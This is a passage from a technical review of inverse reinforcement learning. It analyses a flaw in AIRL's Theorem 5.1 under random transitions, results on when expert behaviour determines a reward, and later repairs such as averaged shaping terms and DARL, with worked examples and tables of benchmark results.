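Exact coincidences like a fair coin are rare. Four actions in each of 16 states, with fully random transitions, give 48 independent-looking vectors for the 15 dimensions needed, so completeness would almost certainly hold. But near-coincidences can be nearly as harmful. Suppose that from state 1 alone, action b led to state 1 with probability 0.49 and to state 3 with probability 0.51. The condition would then hold, and perfect knowledge of the expert's policy would determine the reward. But an error of 0.01 in the estimated log-odds in state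 1 would change the estimated reward gap between states 1 and 3 by 2. How far the environment is from violating the condition is therefore more informative than whether the condition holds.

### The error in Theorem 5.1

The three-state environment contradicts Theorem 5.1 of the AIRL paper, which applies to any IRL method. Under that theorem, if the true reward r(s) depends only on the state and the dynamics satisfy the decomposability condition, then any state-only reward r'(s) that produces the same optimal policy in that environment is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. The theorem doesn't require deterministic transitions. Theorem C.1 is unaffected because it assumes deterministic dynamics.

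Adding (1, 0, −1) to r gives a second reward, r'. Both rewards depend only on the state, all states are linked, and the two rewards produce the same policy. If the transitions change so that b always leads to state 1, the two rewards produce different policies, so r' is not disentangled.

Most of the proof is sound. Fu and colleagues write r' as r + φ and correctly derive

φ(s) = γE[f(s')] − f(s) for all s and a,

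where f here stands for the difference between the two value functions and not for AIRL's score. The next sentence states that "all successor states from s must have the same potential". That does not follow. The equation requires the *expected* potential to be the same for every action. In the example, f = (−1, 0, 1) has an expected value of zero after either action, although its values at the three possible next states are all different. When transitions are deterministic, the expectation is just the value at the one next state, and the step is valid.

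Cao and colleagues noted in 2021 that linked states do not guarantee a recoverable reward. In their example, every transition is possible, so all the states are linked, but there is only one action. The agent never has a choice, so its behavior reveals nothing about the reward. This refutes the proof's claim that r' must equal r plus a constant, but not the theorem's conclusion, since an agent with only one action follows the same policy under every reward and every dynamics. Adding a second action with identical effects refutes the conclusion too. The expert would then choose between the two actions at random under any reward, but the reward would matter once a change in the dynamics made their effects differ.

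A year later, Gleave and Toyer stated all their AIRL theorems for deterministic dynamics. Their version of Theorem 5.1 has the word "deterministic" in bold and also requires γ to be positive. Its proof begins with random transitions and keeps the expectation until determinism allows them to remove it, so it is easy to see where the assumption enters. They do not say that the original is false or give a counterexample. After their final theorem, they remark that under random transitions there may be no function of s and s' that always equals the advantage, so they had already identified the realizability problem in 2022. Kang contributed the completeness condition for AIRL and explicitly distinguished a score that cannot match from a match that does not determine the reward.

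In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed a different replacement for decomposability. They average the transition probabilities over the expert's actions into a single matrix P. They then require P − I to have rank n − 1, where I is the identity matrix. They argue that the error in the value function then becomes constant as γ approaches 1.

The theorem still fails under this condition. A reward is recoverable only to the extent that the expert's choices between actions reveal it, and averaging over actions discards the comparison between them. In the three-state example, all the rows of P are identical and P − I has rank 2, as required, but the expert's choices still don't reveal (1, 0, −1). The argument also treats the error in the reward as zero when solving for the error in the value function, even though the error in the reward is the unknown.

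The averaged transition probabilities P don't determine whether the reward can be recovered, as Zhang and colleagues' own example shows. States 1 and 3 lead only to themselves, and state 2 leads to each of the three states with probability 1/3. The paper presents this as a case where the states are linked and recovery fails, but two different environments can produce the same P. If the expert has three actions in state 2, each leading with certainty to a different state, and chooses each with equal probability, the environment is deterministic and the reward can be recovered by Theorem C.1. If the environment picks the outcome at random whatever the expert does, any reward fits.

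### RiskyPath

The trajectory model from which AIRL descends has an older problem, which is that it is biased towards gambles when transitions are random. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with RiskyPath, which they simplified from an example in Brian Ziebart's thesis. The agent starts in s₀ and wants to reach s₂, which gives a reward of 1. The safe route goes through s₁. A risky action leads straight to s₂ half the time and otherwise to s₃, where the reward is −100, so any sensible agent takes the safe route.

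To adapt the maximum-entropy formula to random transitions, one can multiply in their probabilities:

p(τ) ∝ P(transitions in τ) × exp(R(τ)).

Suppose each step spent in s₂ gives a reward of 1, so that arriving a step earlier is worth 1 more. A successful shortcut then has weight ½ × e ≈ 1.36 relative to the safe route. Under the model, the agent arrives by the shortcut more often than by the safe route, while disasters hardly ever happen, because their weight contains the exponential of a large negative number. No policy can achieve this, because an agent that always takes the risky action reaches s₃ half the time. The model treats good luck as something the agent can choose, with a reward penalty of log 2 ≈ 0.69. The original formula leaves out the transition probabilities altogether, which removes even this penalty.

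Maximum causal entropy IRL avoids the error by modelling the expert as a soft-optimal policy, which evaluates each action by its average result. Gleave and Toyer explain the difference by splitting the entropy of a whole trajectory into the entropy of the agent's choices plus the entropy of the environment's responses. Maximising the total favours actions with uncertain outcomes, whereas causal entropy counts only the agent's choices.

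*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) adapts RiskyPath as one of its small diagnostic tests for algorithms that learn from people. In this version an episode lasts five steps, and the agent can also wait in s₁. (The main text gives the outcomes of the risky action as s₂ and s₃, but an appendix lists them as s₁ and s₂, which would make the action harmless.) The demonstrations came from an optimal expert, which always takes the safe route. Each algorithm ran with 15 random seeds for 500,000 steps, and the score was the exact expected return of the policy it learned.

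Maximum-entropy IRL did poorly and maximum causal entropy IRL did well, as the theory predicts. Maximum-entropy IRL struggled because a state-only reward can't fit the expert under its trajectory model. In that model, replacing a step in s₂ with a step in s₁ multiplies a trajectory's probability by exp(r(s₁) − r(s₂)). So r(s₁) would have to be well above r(s₂) to make successful shortcuts rare, but well below it to explain why the expert doesn't wait in s₁.

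Freire and colleagues report that the other algorithms they tested, including AIRL, avoided the risky behaviour. They attribute this to the algorithms evaluating state-action pairs one at a time instead of whole trajectories. They tested AIRL using two code bases, one of them with both a state-only and an action-dependent reward.

The state-only score has the same conflict as the trajectory model. In AIRL's formula, arriving in s₂ scores γ(h(s₂) − h(s₁)) more than arriving in s₁, whichever state the agent comes from. A score that rewards leaving s₁ for s₂ must therefore reward a successful jump from s₀ to s₂ by the same margin. AIRL's imitator can still learn to avoid the shortcut because it trains by acting in the environment. Half of its attempts at the shortcut end in s₃, and a low enough score for arriving in s₃ outweighs the successes.

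Recovery fails in the slip example because the score contains h at the state where the agent happened to land. An unrestricted score f(s,a) would still equal log π_E(a|s) at the matched optimum, however random the transitions were. This qualifies one of Kang's explanations. Kang's summary attributes AIRL's failure to recover the advantage under random transitions to the trajectory model it was derived from. Following Cao and colleagues, Kang calls that model myopic because it adds up one-step scores without accounting for what the agent can control.

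AIRL's success on RiskyPath is evidence that it learned a good policy, not that it recovered the reward. The expert never takes the risky action, so the demonstrations contain no random transitions. The discriminator only has to give the risky action a low score, and it can do that without learning that s₂ has reward 1 or that s₃ has reward −100.

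## What expert behaviour can determine about a reward: identification results from 2002 to 2026

In the slip example, AIRL recovered less than half of a reward gap that the demonstrations determined exactly. In the three-state example, the demonstrations didn't determine the reward, so every method would have failed. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what a perfect observer could infer from the dynamics, the discount factor and the expert's exact action probabilities.

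### All the rewards that fit one expert

For fixed dynamics and a fixed γ, two rewards r₁(s,a) and r₂(s,a) produce the same soft-optimal policy exactly when some function Φ of state satisfies

r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')|s,a] for every s and a.

Kang credits this result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice models in 2002. Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding result for entropy-regularised MDPs.

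One direction is the earlier shaping argument, with the sign of Φ reversed. For the other, suppose the policies are equal. Their log-probabilities are then equal too, so

r₁(s,a) + γE[V₁(s')] − V₁(s) = r₂(s,a) + γE[V₂(s')] − V₂(s),

and rearranging gives the formula with Φ = V₁ − V₂.

Cao and colleagues also show how to construct every reward that fits a policy π. Choose any function v of state and set

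r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a].

Then r(s,a) + γE[v(s')|s,a] equals log π(a|s) + v(s), and the log-sum-exp of this over actions is v(s), because the probabilities sum to one. So v solves the soft Bellman equations and π is the soft-optimal policy. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk numbers but a policy has only n(k − 1) independent ones, and the n values of v make up the difference.

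Therefore, no method can recover an action-dependent reward from one expert in one environment without further assumptions, so AIRL's failure to do so is not a defect of its design. It also follows that any policy that gives every action some probability, however foolish, is soft-optimal for some reward. If the reward may depend on the action, such behaviour cannot refute the assumption that the expert is soft-optimal.

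A fixed rule can still select one reward from this family. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to do this and proves how accurately a finite sample determines the selected reward. With more data, the estimate approaches that reward, which need not be the expert's own.

### When a state-only reward is unique

If the reward depends only on the state, it cancels from the comparison between two actions:

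log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ(E[V(s')|s,a] − E[V(s')|s,b]).

Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits the expert if and only if some function V solves all these equations. In that case, the reward is unique up to a constant if and only if the dynamics satisfy the completeness condition. This condition, which Kang applied to AIRL, was already in their 2021 paper.

They also give a simpler test. Suppose every state has at least as many actions with linearly independent next-state distributions as it has possible next states. Weighted combinations of the actions can then reproduce a deterministic move to each of those next states. The reward is therefore unique up to a constant exactly when the decomposability condition holds, as in deterministic environments.

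The slip example has two actions and two possible next states, and it passes this test. The three-state example also has two actions but has three possible next states, and it fails. Failing doesn't prove that the rewards are unrecoverable, because the fully random 16-state environment described earlier also fails and its rewards are almost certainly recoverable.

For deterministic dynamics, then, the 2017 theorem asks no more of the environment than any other method would have to.

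### Is recovery usually possible?

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that it is. The paper uses the earlier rank condition, which requires P − I to have rank n − 1, where n is the number of states and P is the transition matrix averaged over the expert's actions. It draws each row of P from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats all lists of probabilities as equally likely, and lets n grow. With high probability, one singular value of P − I is zero and the others differ from 1 by at most about n^(−1/4). Singular values measure how strongly a matrix scales vectors, so values near 1 mean that solving the equations does not magnify errors much. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with the theory, and the proof extends to cases where obstacles block some transitions from a few states. The paper concludes that poor transfer comes from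 the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside AIRL, not from AIRL's design.

The condition it shows to be likely is weak. P − I has rank n − 1 whenever the expert, from any starting state, ends up in the same group of states and keeps revisiting them. Drawing the transition probabilities from a flat Dirichlet distribution makes every transition possible, so the condition holds with probability 1 for any number of states. But, as noted earlier, averaging over actions discards the comparison between actions that reveals a reward.

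If the rows for two actions are independent flat Dirichlet draws, the difference between the two actions' transition matrices also has rank n − 1 with probability 1, so error-free observations of the expert would be enough to recover a state-only reward. But the singular values near 1 came from the matrix I, which cancels when one action's equation is subtracted from another's. Each action spreads the agent over hundreds of states, so the average future is nearly the same whichever action the expert takes. The largest singular value of the difference is therefore only about 2√(2/n), or 0.09 with 900 states, and errors in the expert's log-odds become at least ten times larger in the inferred values.

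The paper also does not resolve the realizability failure. Its main lemma assumes that AIRL has recovered a state-only reward that already produces the optimal policy, but the slip example shows that AIRL may never find one. A flat Dirichlet prior makes the problem worse, because every action can then lead to every state, and AIRL's score can equal the advantage only if h is constant.

Many real environments also have exogenous variables, which such a prior excludes. These variables, such as the weather, customer demand and stock prices, change over time but do not respond to the agent's actions. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove that they leave the reward ambiguous however many experts one observes. For example, a farmer's choices may show how sunshine affects the value of planting,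 but not whether the farmer enjoys sunshine for its own sake. A bonus for sunny days adds the same amount to the future value of every action, so it never changes a choice.

Exogenous variables also show that completeness can fail without a numerical coincidence. If tomorrow's weather is random and the farmer can move to any field, every combination of weather and field is linked to every other. The decomposability condition then holds, but the farmer's behaviour still doesn't determine the bonus for sunshine. This does no harm as long as nobody can control the weather, but it would matter in a greenhouse with adjustable lamps.

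### An expert with a deadline

Expert behaviour can reveal more about the reward when the task ends after a fixed number of steps than when it continues forever. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021) studies this fixed-length case in deterministic environments, where the reward function stays the same at every step and there is no reward after the last one. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random transitions and known final rewards. The reward may depend on the action as well as the state.

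The expert's final choice shows how the immediate rewards of the actions available in that state compare, because no future remains. Earlier choices show how much the expert wants to reach each state with a given number of steps left. In deterministic environments, one sufficient condition for identification is that every state can be reached from the start and that two round trips from the start have lengths with no common factor greater than 1. The episode must also be long enough for these trips.

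Cao and colleagues give an example with three states. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. B and C are linked, but A is linked to neither, so the 2017 theorem does not apply. Adding 1 to the reward in A and subtracting γ from the reward in B does not change the expert's behaviour in an endless task, because the agent always goes from B to A and the two changes cancel. But if the task ends at B, the agent receives the penalty without the bonus, so an expert with this altered reward would avoid B at the last opportunity. The round trips from A take two steps (through B) and three steps (through C then B). A horizon of seven steps is enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

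In a deterministic environment where every state is reachable from every other, decomposability implies the round-trip condition, but the example shows that the reverse is false. The checkerboard grid fails both conditions because every round trip on it has an even length.

This approach requires the expert's action probabilities at each time step, and estimating them takes many separate episodes. The original AIRL cannot use this information because its functions do not depend on the time remaining. To use it, AIRL would need h and the policy to depend on time, but not g.

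### Anchor actions

The econometricians' remedy, fixing the reward r₀(s) of one action a₀ in every state, also removes the ambiguity. They often assume that doing nothing, such as not entering a market, earns zero. Kang gives a proof in three steps that this anchor action determines everything else:

1. The log-odds of any action a against a₀ equal Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,a₀).
2. For the anchor action, the policy formula and the Bellman equation combine to give V*(s) = r₀(s) − log π(a₀|s) + γE[V*(s')|s,a₀]. Only V* is unknown, and for γ below 1 the equation has exactly one bounded solution.
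3. V* gives Q*(s,a₀), the log-odds give Q* for the other actions, and r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γE[V*(s')|s,a].

The proof works with random transitions, action-dependent rewards and states that are not linked.

In this example, a machine is either new or worn, and the discount factor is γ = 0.5. Its operator can idle it, which earns nothing and leaves it as it is, or run it. Running a new machine wears it out half the time, and a worn machine stays worn. The analyst sees the operator idle a new machine 25% of the time and a worn one 50%.

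Since idling changes nothing, step 2 reduces to V* = −2 log π(idle). This gives 2.77 for a new machine and 1.39 for a worn one. The average value after running a new machine is then 2.08, and the reward for running it is

log 0.75 + 2.77 − 0.5 × 2.08 ≈ 1.45.

The same calculation for a worn machine gives a reward of 0. For running a new machine, the log-odds alone would have given 1.10, which is 0.35 too low because they also include the discounted loss from expected wear.

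An analyst who assumed a state-only reward would also match the expert's behaviour exactly here, but with a very different reward. Under that reward, a worn machine is worth 2.89 more per step than a new one, and the operator runs new machines to wear them out. An agent trained on it would refuse a free repair. An exact match to the expert's behaviour therefore does not show that a state-only assumption is correct.

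The anchor assumption is also untestable from these data. If the true reward for idling a worn machine were −0.5, the same behaviour would imply a reward of −0.5 for running a worn machine and 1.70 for running a new one. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it excludes no behaviour, but predictions for a new environment can still depend on whether the anchor's value is right.

*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) turns this argument into an algorithm for large problems. PQR stands for policy, Q-function and reward, which the algorithm estimates in that order. It can use AIRL to estimate the expert's policy, without trying to separate g from h. A neural network then learns the anchor action's Q-values from the steps where the expert took that action. A second network estimates the expected future value after each action, and the algorithm subtracts this from Q to get the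 reward.

Geng and colleagues prove that their method recovers the reward exactly when the policy and transitions are known, and they bound the error when the transitions must be estimated. They argue that assuming a known anchor is more realistic in many economic settings than AIRL's assumptions of deterministic transitions and a state-only reward. The method needs an anchor that the expert takes reasonably often. If the anchor is staying out of a market and the firm almost always enters, there are few observations for learning the anchor's Q-values.

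### Two discount factors or two environments

A second set of demonstrations can replace the anchor if the reward stays the same while the discount factor or the dynamics change. Suppose the machine's operator also works at a site that closes after the current step, so γ is effectively zero. The log-odds there equal the differences in immediate reward. The operator runs a new machine 81% of the time at this site (log-odds of 1.45), compared with 75% at the original site (1.10). This difference implies that a new machine's future value is 1.39 higher than a worn one's. Substituting this into the Bellman equation shows that idling earns the same reward in both states, which the anchor method requires as an assumption.

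Cao and colleagues prove that two experts determine an action-dependent reward up to a constant if their environments are "value-distinguishing", meaning that no non-constant change to one expert's values can offset a non-constant change to the other's. Rolland and colleagues turn this into a test that a computer can run. They write the requirement that both experts share a reward as a system of linear equations for the two value functions. The reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if the system's matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states.

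When only the discount factor differs, Rolland and colleagues show that the test reduces to the completeness condition. To see why, let w₁ and w₂ be changes to the two value functions that leave both policies and the shared reward consistent. Then

w₁(s) − w₂(s) = E[γ₁w₁(s') − γ₂w₂(s')|s,a] for every action a.

The left side does not depend on the action, so completeness implies that γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ is constant. The equation then gives w₁ − w₂ the same constant value, and since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, w₁ and w₂ must both be constant. A second discount factor removes the need to assume a state-only reward, but it doesn't weaken the conditions on the environment.

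Cao and colleagues tested this in a randomly generated environment with ten states and five actions. They first fitted rewards to one expert with γ = 0.95, starting from six random points. All six fitted rewards closely reproduced the expert's policy, but none matched the true reward. Adding a second expert with γ = 0.25 recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large. The test used exact policies and transitions, so it shows what two experts can determine in principle, but not how much data is needed.

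When transitions are estimated, the rank can be misleading, because tiny errors may make an unsolvable system appear solvable. Cao and colleagues suggest checking how close the equations are to losing a further dimension. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which any reward that fits two experts produces the right policy in a specified third environment, so full recovery is not always necessary.

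### Sparsity and other priors

An analyst with only one expert can instead assume that the reward is simple. Rolland and colleagues consider rewards that are weighted sums of a few known features, which leaves fewer unknowns. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that may change during a task of fixed length, and look for the one that fits the expert with the fewest changes. Kim and colleagues assume an unchanging reward, which is the special case of no changes.

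Their algorithm starts at the end of the task and works backwards, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain it. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. The experiment used a grid of 25 squares, five actions, 50 time steps and a reward that changed five times. The algorithm found all five changes when given the exact policy. It found an average of 1.1 changes from 200,000 trajectories and 4.1 from two million, and it needed eight million to find all five reliably. With less data, a simpler but incorrect reward is still compatible with the estimated policy, so the prior favours it.

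Another possible prior is that the rewards at all time steps are combinations of a few unknown features. Shehab and colleagues learned such a reward from the exact policy and used it in two altered grids, measuring how well the resulting policies predicted the behaviour of a truly optimal agent. These policies closed 94% of the gap between the old policy and the optimal one in the grid with added walls, and 73% in the grid where some squares became sticky. In the grid with walls, two competing IRL methods did worse than the old policy left unchanged. The true reward in this test had the assumed structure, so the result does not show how the method performs when the prior is false.

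### Experts who are not soft-optimal

All these results assume that the expert follows the soft-optimal policy for the assumed discount factor and entropy weight. If it does not, an action-dependent reward can compensate for the error and fit the behaviour equally well. Suppose the machine's operator ignores wear and runs a new machine 81% of the time for its immediate reward of 1.45. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.5, and correctly takes idling to earn nothing, will infer a reward of 1.93. This reward reproduces the operator's behaviour perfectly. But if running stopped causing wear, the analyst would predict that the operator runs new machines 87% of the time, when the actual rate would still be 81%.

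An expert that always takes the best action never idles a new machine, so the probability of idling one is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. A common correction adds half an observation to each count. If a worn machine is still idle half the time, the inferred reward for running a new one would then be 7.6 after 100 observed steps and 11.1 after 1,000, and would keep rising with more data. Its size therefore reflects the amount of data and the correction, not the operator's preferences.

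Restricting the reward to the state can expose such errors because it usually leaves more equations than unknowns. If no V solves them, at least one assumption is false, but we cannot tell from this alone whether the expert is biased, the discount factor is wrong or the reward depends on the action. In that case, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares solution, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible in a certain sense.

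Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what a likelihood-based method finds when no reward in the permitted class explains the expert. With unlimited data, it returns a reward whose soft-optimal policy is as close as possible to the expert's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their trajectories. For rewards that are linear in known features, they prove that the squared error in the parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of trajectories.

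That error is the distance from the best-fitting reward in the class, which may not be the reward the expert was pursuing. It also gives no weight to changes in the reward that do not affect behaviour in the original environment, though these may matter in a new one. More demonstrations can therefore quickly increase an analyst's confidence in a reward that predicts the expert well in the original environment but badly in others.

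## Repairs that change the shaping term, 2022 to 2026

When transitions are random, AIRL's score goes wrong because it contains h at the state where the agent happened to land. The direct repair is to replace that value with its average over all the states where the agent might have landed:

f(s,a) = g + γE[h(s')|s,a] − h(s).

The score then depends only on the state and action, as the soft advantage does. Computing the average requires the transition probabilities, which AIRL didn't need, so the repaired method must also learn a model of the environment. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the form of AIRL's discriminator and learns this model with seven neural networks, each of which predicts a Gaussian distribution over next states.

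### The slip example, repaired

In the slip example the reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, γ = 0.5, and a move succeeds 80% of the time. AIRL's own score gave a reward gap of about 0.36. With the averaged score and a state-only g, matching the expert's soft advantages requires:

| State and action | Equation |
|---|---|
| A, go to A | g(A) + 0.5(0.8h(A) + 0.2h(B)) − h(A) = −0.554 |
| A, go to B | g(A) + 0.5(0.2h(A) + 0.8h(B)) − h(A) = −0.854 |
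| B, go to A | g(B) + 0.5(0.8h(A) + 0.2h(B)) − h(B) = −0.554 |
| B, go to B | g(B) + 0.5(0.2h(A) + 0.8h(B)) − h(B) = −0.854 |

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.3(h(A) − h(B)) = 0.3, so h is 1 higher in A. Subtracting the third from the first gives g(A) − g(B) = h(A) − h(B), so the reward gap is also 1, the correct value. Setting h(B) = 0, for instance, gives h(A) = 1, g(A) = 0.046 and g(B) = −0.954. The score now equals A* for every action, so the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and an imitator that has matched the expert has no incentive to change.

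This calculation uses the true success rate, but the method has to learn it. With a learned rate of 90%, the same equations would give a reward gap of 0.75. With 70%, they would give 1.5. In both cases the score would still match the expert's log-probabilities exactly, so the discriminator would not reveal the error. Model errors distort the inferred reward more when the actions have similar effects. If the true success rate were 60% and the learned rate were 55%, the inferred gap would be 2.

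### What the repair leaves open

Zhan and colleagues use a reward term R(s,a) that may depend on the action, unlike the state-only g in the slip example, so the shaping ambiguity returns. Any h fits the expert perfectly with a suitable R, and h = 0 makes R the soft advantage. The repair still improves on AIRL in one respect, because the averaged score also admits the true reward, with h = V*. With AIRL's original score and an action-dependent reward term, an exact match in this example forced h to be constant, which left the advantage as the only solution. But the training objective does not favor the true reward over the other solutions.

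Zhan and colleagues prove that their shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics, if the average in the score uses the dynamics in which the agent is acting. Moving the complete score to a new environment therefore requires learning a new transition model first. With the old model, the score would reward actions based on the states they led to in the old environment.

Restricting g to the state removes the freedom to choose h only if the environment satisfies the completeness condition. Kang points out that averaging makes it possible for the score to match but doesn't ensure that the environment satisfies this condition. In the earlier three-state example, one action leads to state 2 and the other to state 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the true rewards are 3, 1 and −3. AIRL's original score fitted the expert with rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The averaged score fits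 equally well with those rewards, with the true ones, or with −3, 1 and 3, which give the worst state the highest reward. Fixing the reward of one anchor action in every state would remove this ambiguity and is compatible with the averaged score, but Zhan and colleagues do not impose it.

### What the theorems guarantee

The paper's link to maximum likelihood requires the same assumptions as Gleave and Toyer's result for AIRL, except that it allows random transitions. Both assume no discounting, but the paper's experiments use γ = 0.99.

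A second theorem concerns errors in the transition model. Let ε bound the total variation distance between the true and learned next-state distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of states. Let |S| be the number of states and R_max the largest reward. For every reward that is consistent with the expert under the true dynamics, the theorem says, some reward consistent with the expert under the learned dynamics differs from it by at most

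γ/(1 − γ) · |S| · ε · R_max.

The proof constructs this second reward by keeping the first reward's value function V fixed and adjusting the reward to offset the change in E[V(s')]. The construction requires knowing the first reward, so a learner cannot use it to find the second.

In the slip example, if the model puts the success rate at 70% instead of 80%, then ε = 0.1 and the bound is 0.2. Applying the same construction to the soft-optimal expert gives "go to A" a reward of 1.05 in A and 0.05 in B, and "go to B" a reward of 0.95 in A and −0.05 in B. Every entry is within 0.05 of the truth. But a state-only g cannot represent this reward, and fitting one gives the gap of 1.5 found above. Even after the best constant shift, the fitted reward is wrong by 0.25 in each state, which exceeds the bound. An action-dependent R can represent the more accurate reward, but it can also represent every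 other reward that fits.

The theorem also assumes that the expert is a strict maximiser, although the method assumes a soft-optimal expert. A reward of zero everywhere is always consistent with a strict maximiser. The assumption about ε concerns an average over the states in the data, but the bound covers every state and action. The bound also depends on |S|, which is infinite in the robot tasks on which the paper tests the method. This is easy to fix by replacing |S| with a factor of 2, because the total variation distance already accounts for all the states.

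The paper then bounds the difference between the expert's value in the true environment under the first reward and the best achievable value in the learned environment under the second. For the two rewards constructed in the proof, both values equal V, so the difference is zero however poor the model is. The bound is true but uninformative. It does not include the learned policy's performance in the real environment, which is what a user would want to know.

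### Noisy robots and Atari

Zhan and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 that the agent did not know about. They compared it with AIRL, GAIL and discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), an imitation method that reuses stored experience. On the three walking and running robots, AIRL and GAIL trained for 10 million steps, and DAC and the new method for 1 million. The scores are the best that each method reached:

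| Noisy task | Demonstrations | Expert | AIRL | DAC | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10 | 1,786 | 2,092 | 1,000 | 2,408 |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,516 | 2,744 | 2,007 | 2,859 |
| Half-cheetah | 10 | 1,567 | 464 | 10 | 889 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,000 | 1,114 | 709 | 1,046 | 1,163 |
| Walker | 10 | 3,109 | 1,171 | 101 | 2,509 |
| Walker | 1,000 | 3,269 | 3,051 | 3,531 | 3,498 |

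The new method beats AIRL in every row despite training on a tenth of the data. Its advantage is largest when demonstrations are scarce. On the walker, its score is more than double AIRL's with 10 demonstrations but only 15% higher with 1,000.

These scores measure how well the imitator performs in the environment where it trained. Zhan and colleagues take them as evidence that the method recovers the reward more closely, but they do not train a new agent on the learned rewards, compare those rewards with the true ones, or change the environment. Some of the imitators also did not closely match the expert. On the hopper with 1,000 demonstrations, the imitator scored nearly twice as much as the expert. Reporting each method's best score may explain part of that gap, but an imitator at the matched optimum would score the same as the expert.

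The AIRL baseline is also questionable. On the double pendulum without noise, AIRL scored 355, while GAIL scored 9,324 and both DAC and the new method about 9,360. Random transitions cannot explain a failure on a deterministic task, and GAIL used the same policy optimiser. Something else was wrong with AIRL's training there, and it may have lowered AIRL's scores on the noisy tasks too. The new method did worse than DAC on the half-cheetah without noise, scoring 6,510 against 10,102. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to errors in the transition model, which build up over several predicted steps.

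The Atari test used two games in which the simulator sometimes repeats the previous action, so transitions are random. Each method had 10 demonstrations and 400,000 training steps. On Space Invaders, the new method scored 323, a version of AIRL adapted to images scored 148, and the expert scored 446. On BattleZone, the new method scored 14,400, the adapted AIRL 1,200, and the expert 22,300. For these games, Zhan and colleagues replaced the seven networks with a recurrent model that predicts future images in compressed form, so the two methods also differed greatly in how they processed images.

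### Which change helped?

Besides using the averaged score, the new method differs from AIRL in that it reuses old experience, trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), and supplements real experience with short sequences generated by the transition model. It also mixes in some actions that the policy chose in response to predicted states.

One ablation tests the method without its generated data. On the noisy hopper with 1,000 demonstrations, DAC reached 2,007, ordinary SAC with the averaged score reached 2,695, and the full method reached 2,799. The new discriminator therefore accounts for most of the gain over DAC, while the generated data mainly speeds up training. However, the paper does not isolate the effect of averaging, because DAC's discriminator also lacks a shaping term and the policy's action probability, and the paper does not test the same algorithm with h(s') in place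 of E[h(s')|s,a]. AIRL reached 2,744 on the same task with ten times as many steps, so the new method's clearest benefit is that it needs less experience.

Another ablation varied the size of the transition model on the noisy half-cheetah, using only real experience to train the policy. Enlarging the networks' hidden layers from 8 to 16 and then 32 units reduced the prediction error and clearly improved the imitator's score. Further increases helped less. A very poor model therefore harms the learned score, though this test again measures imitation.

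Averaging makes the right score available to the discriminator, but two familiar problems would prevent an exact match even with a perfect transition model. SAC adds a second entropy bonus, and the discriminator trains on stored steps from past policies. The buffer holds up to a million steps, which is the full length of training, so it never discards steps from the early policies.

### Hiding the next state from the discriminator

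An earlier proposal drops the division into g and h. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) wanted a transferable reward that could depend on the action, because they considered the state-only assumption too strict for many tasks. They start from the formula for a shaped reward under deterministic dynamics, r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s), where T(s,a) is the next state. A discriminator given only the state and action can produce the middle term only by computing the next state internally. Their method, DARL, tries to prevent the discriminator from doing this.

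DARL encodes the state and the action separately and gives the discriminator only the two codes. Another network predicts the next state from the codes. Training adds a penalty, with weight η, on an estimate of the mutual information between the codes and the next state, which measures how much the codes reveal about the next state. The estimate compares how well the network predicts the correct next states with how well it predicts shuffled ones.

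The penalty also removes useful information. In the two-state example without slips, the next state depends only on the action, so a strong penalty would erase the action and leave a reward that depends on the state, as it should. But a running robot's next position and speed depend mostly on its current ones, so a strong penalty would erase the quantities that the true reward measures. Luo and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to both increases and decreases in η, and note that the penalty may prevent the discriminator from reaching its optimum. They prove nothing about which reward the method recovers.

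DARL's other component addresses rewards that fit only the latest policy. In a test on the half-cheetah, Luo and colleagues saved GAIL's discriminator throughout training and applied each saved version to data from policies of varying quality. The early discriminators identified poor behaviour well, but the final one gave it a higher reward than good behaviour. DARL therefore saves its discriminator every 5 iterations over 500 iterations and averages the 100 resulting rewards. Each reward is −log(1 − D), which equals 0.69 everywhere once the learner's policy matches the expert's, so the useful information comes from discriminators saved before then.

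The transfer tests changed gravity at random between episodes in four robot tasks. The researchers trained a new policy on each learned reward and counted how often an update changed the learned and true returns in the same direction:

| Task | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, action-dependent | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
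| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Walker | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

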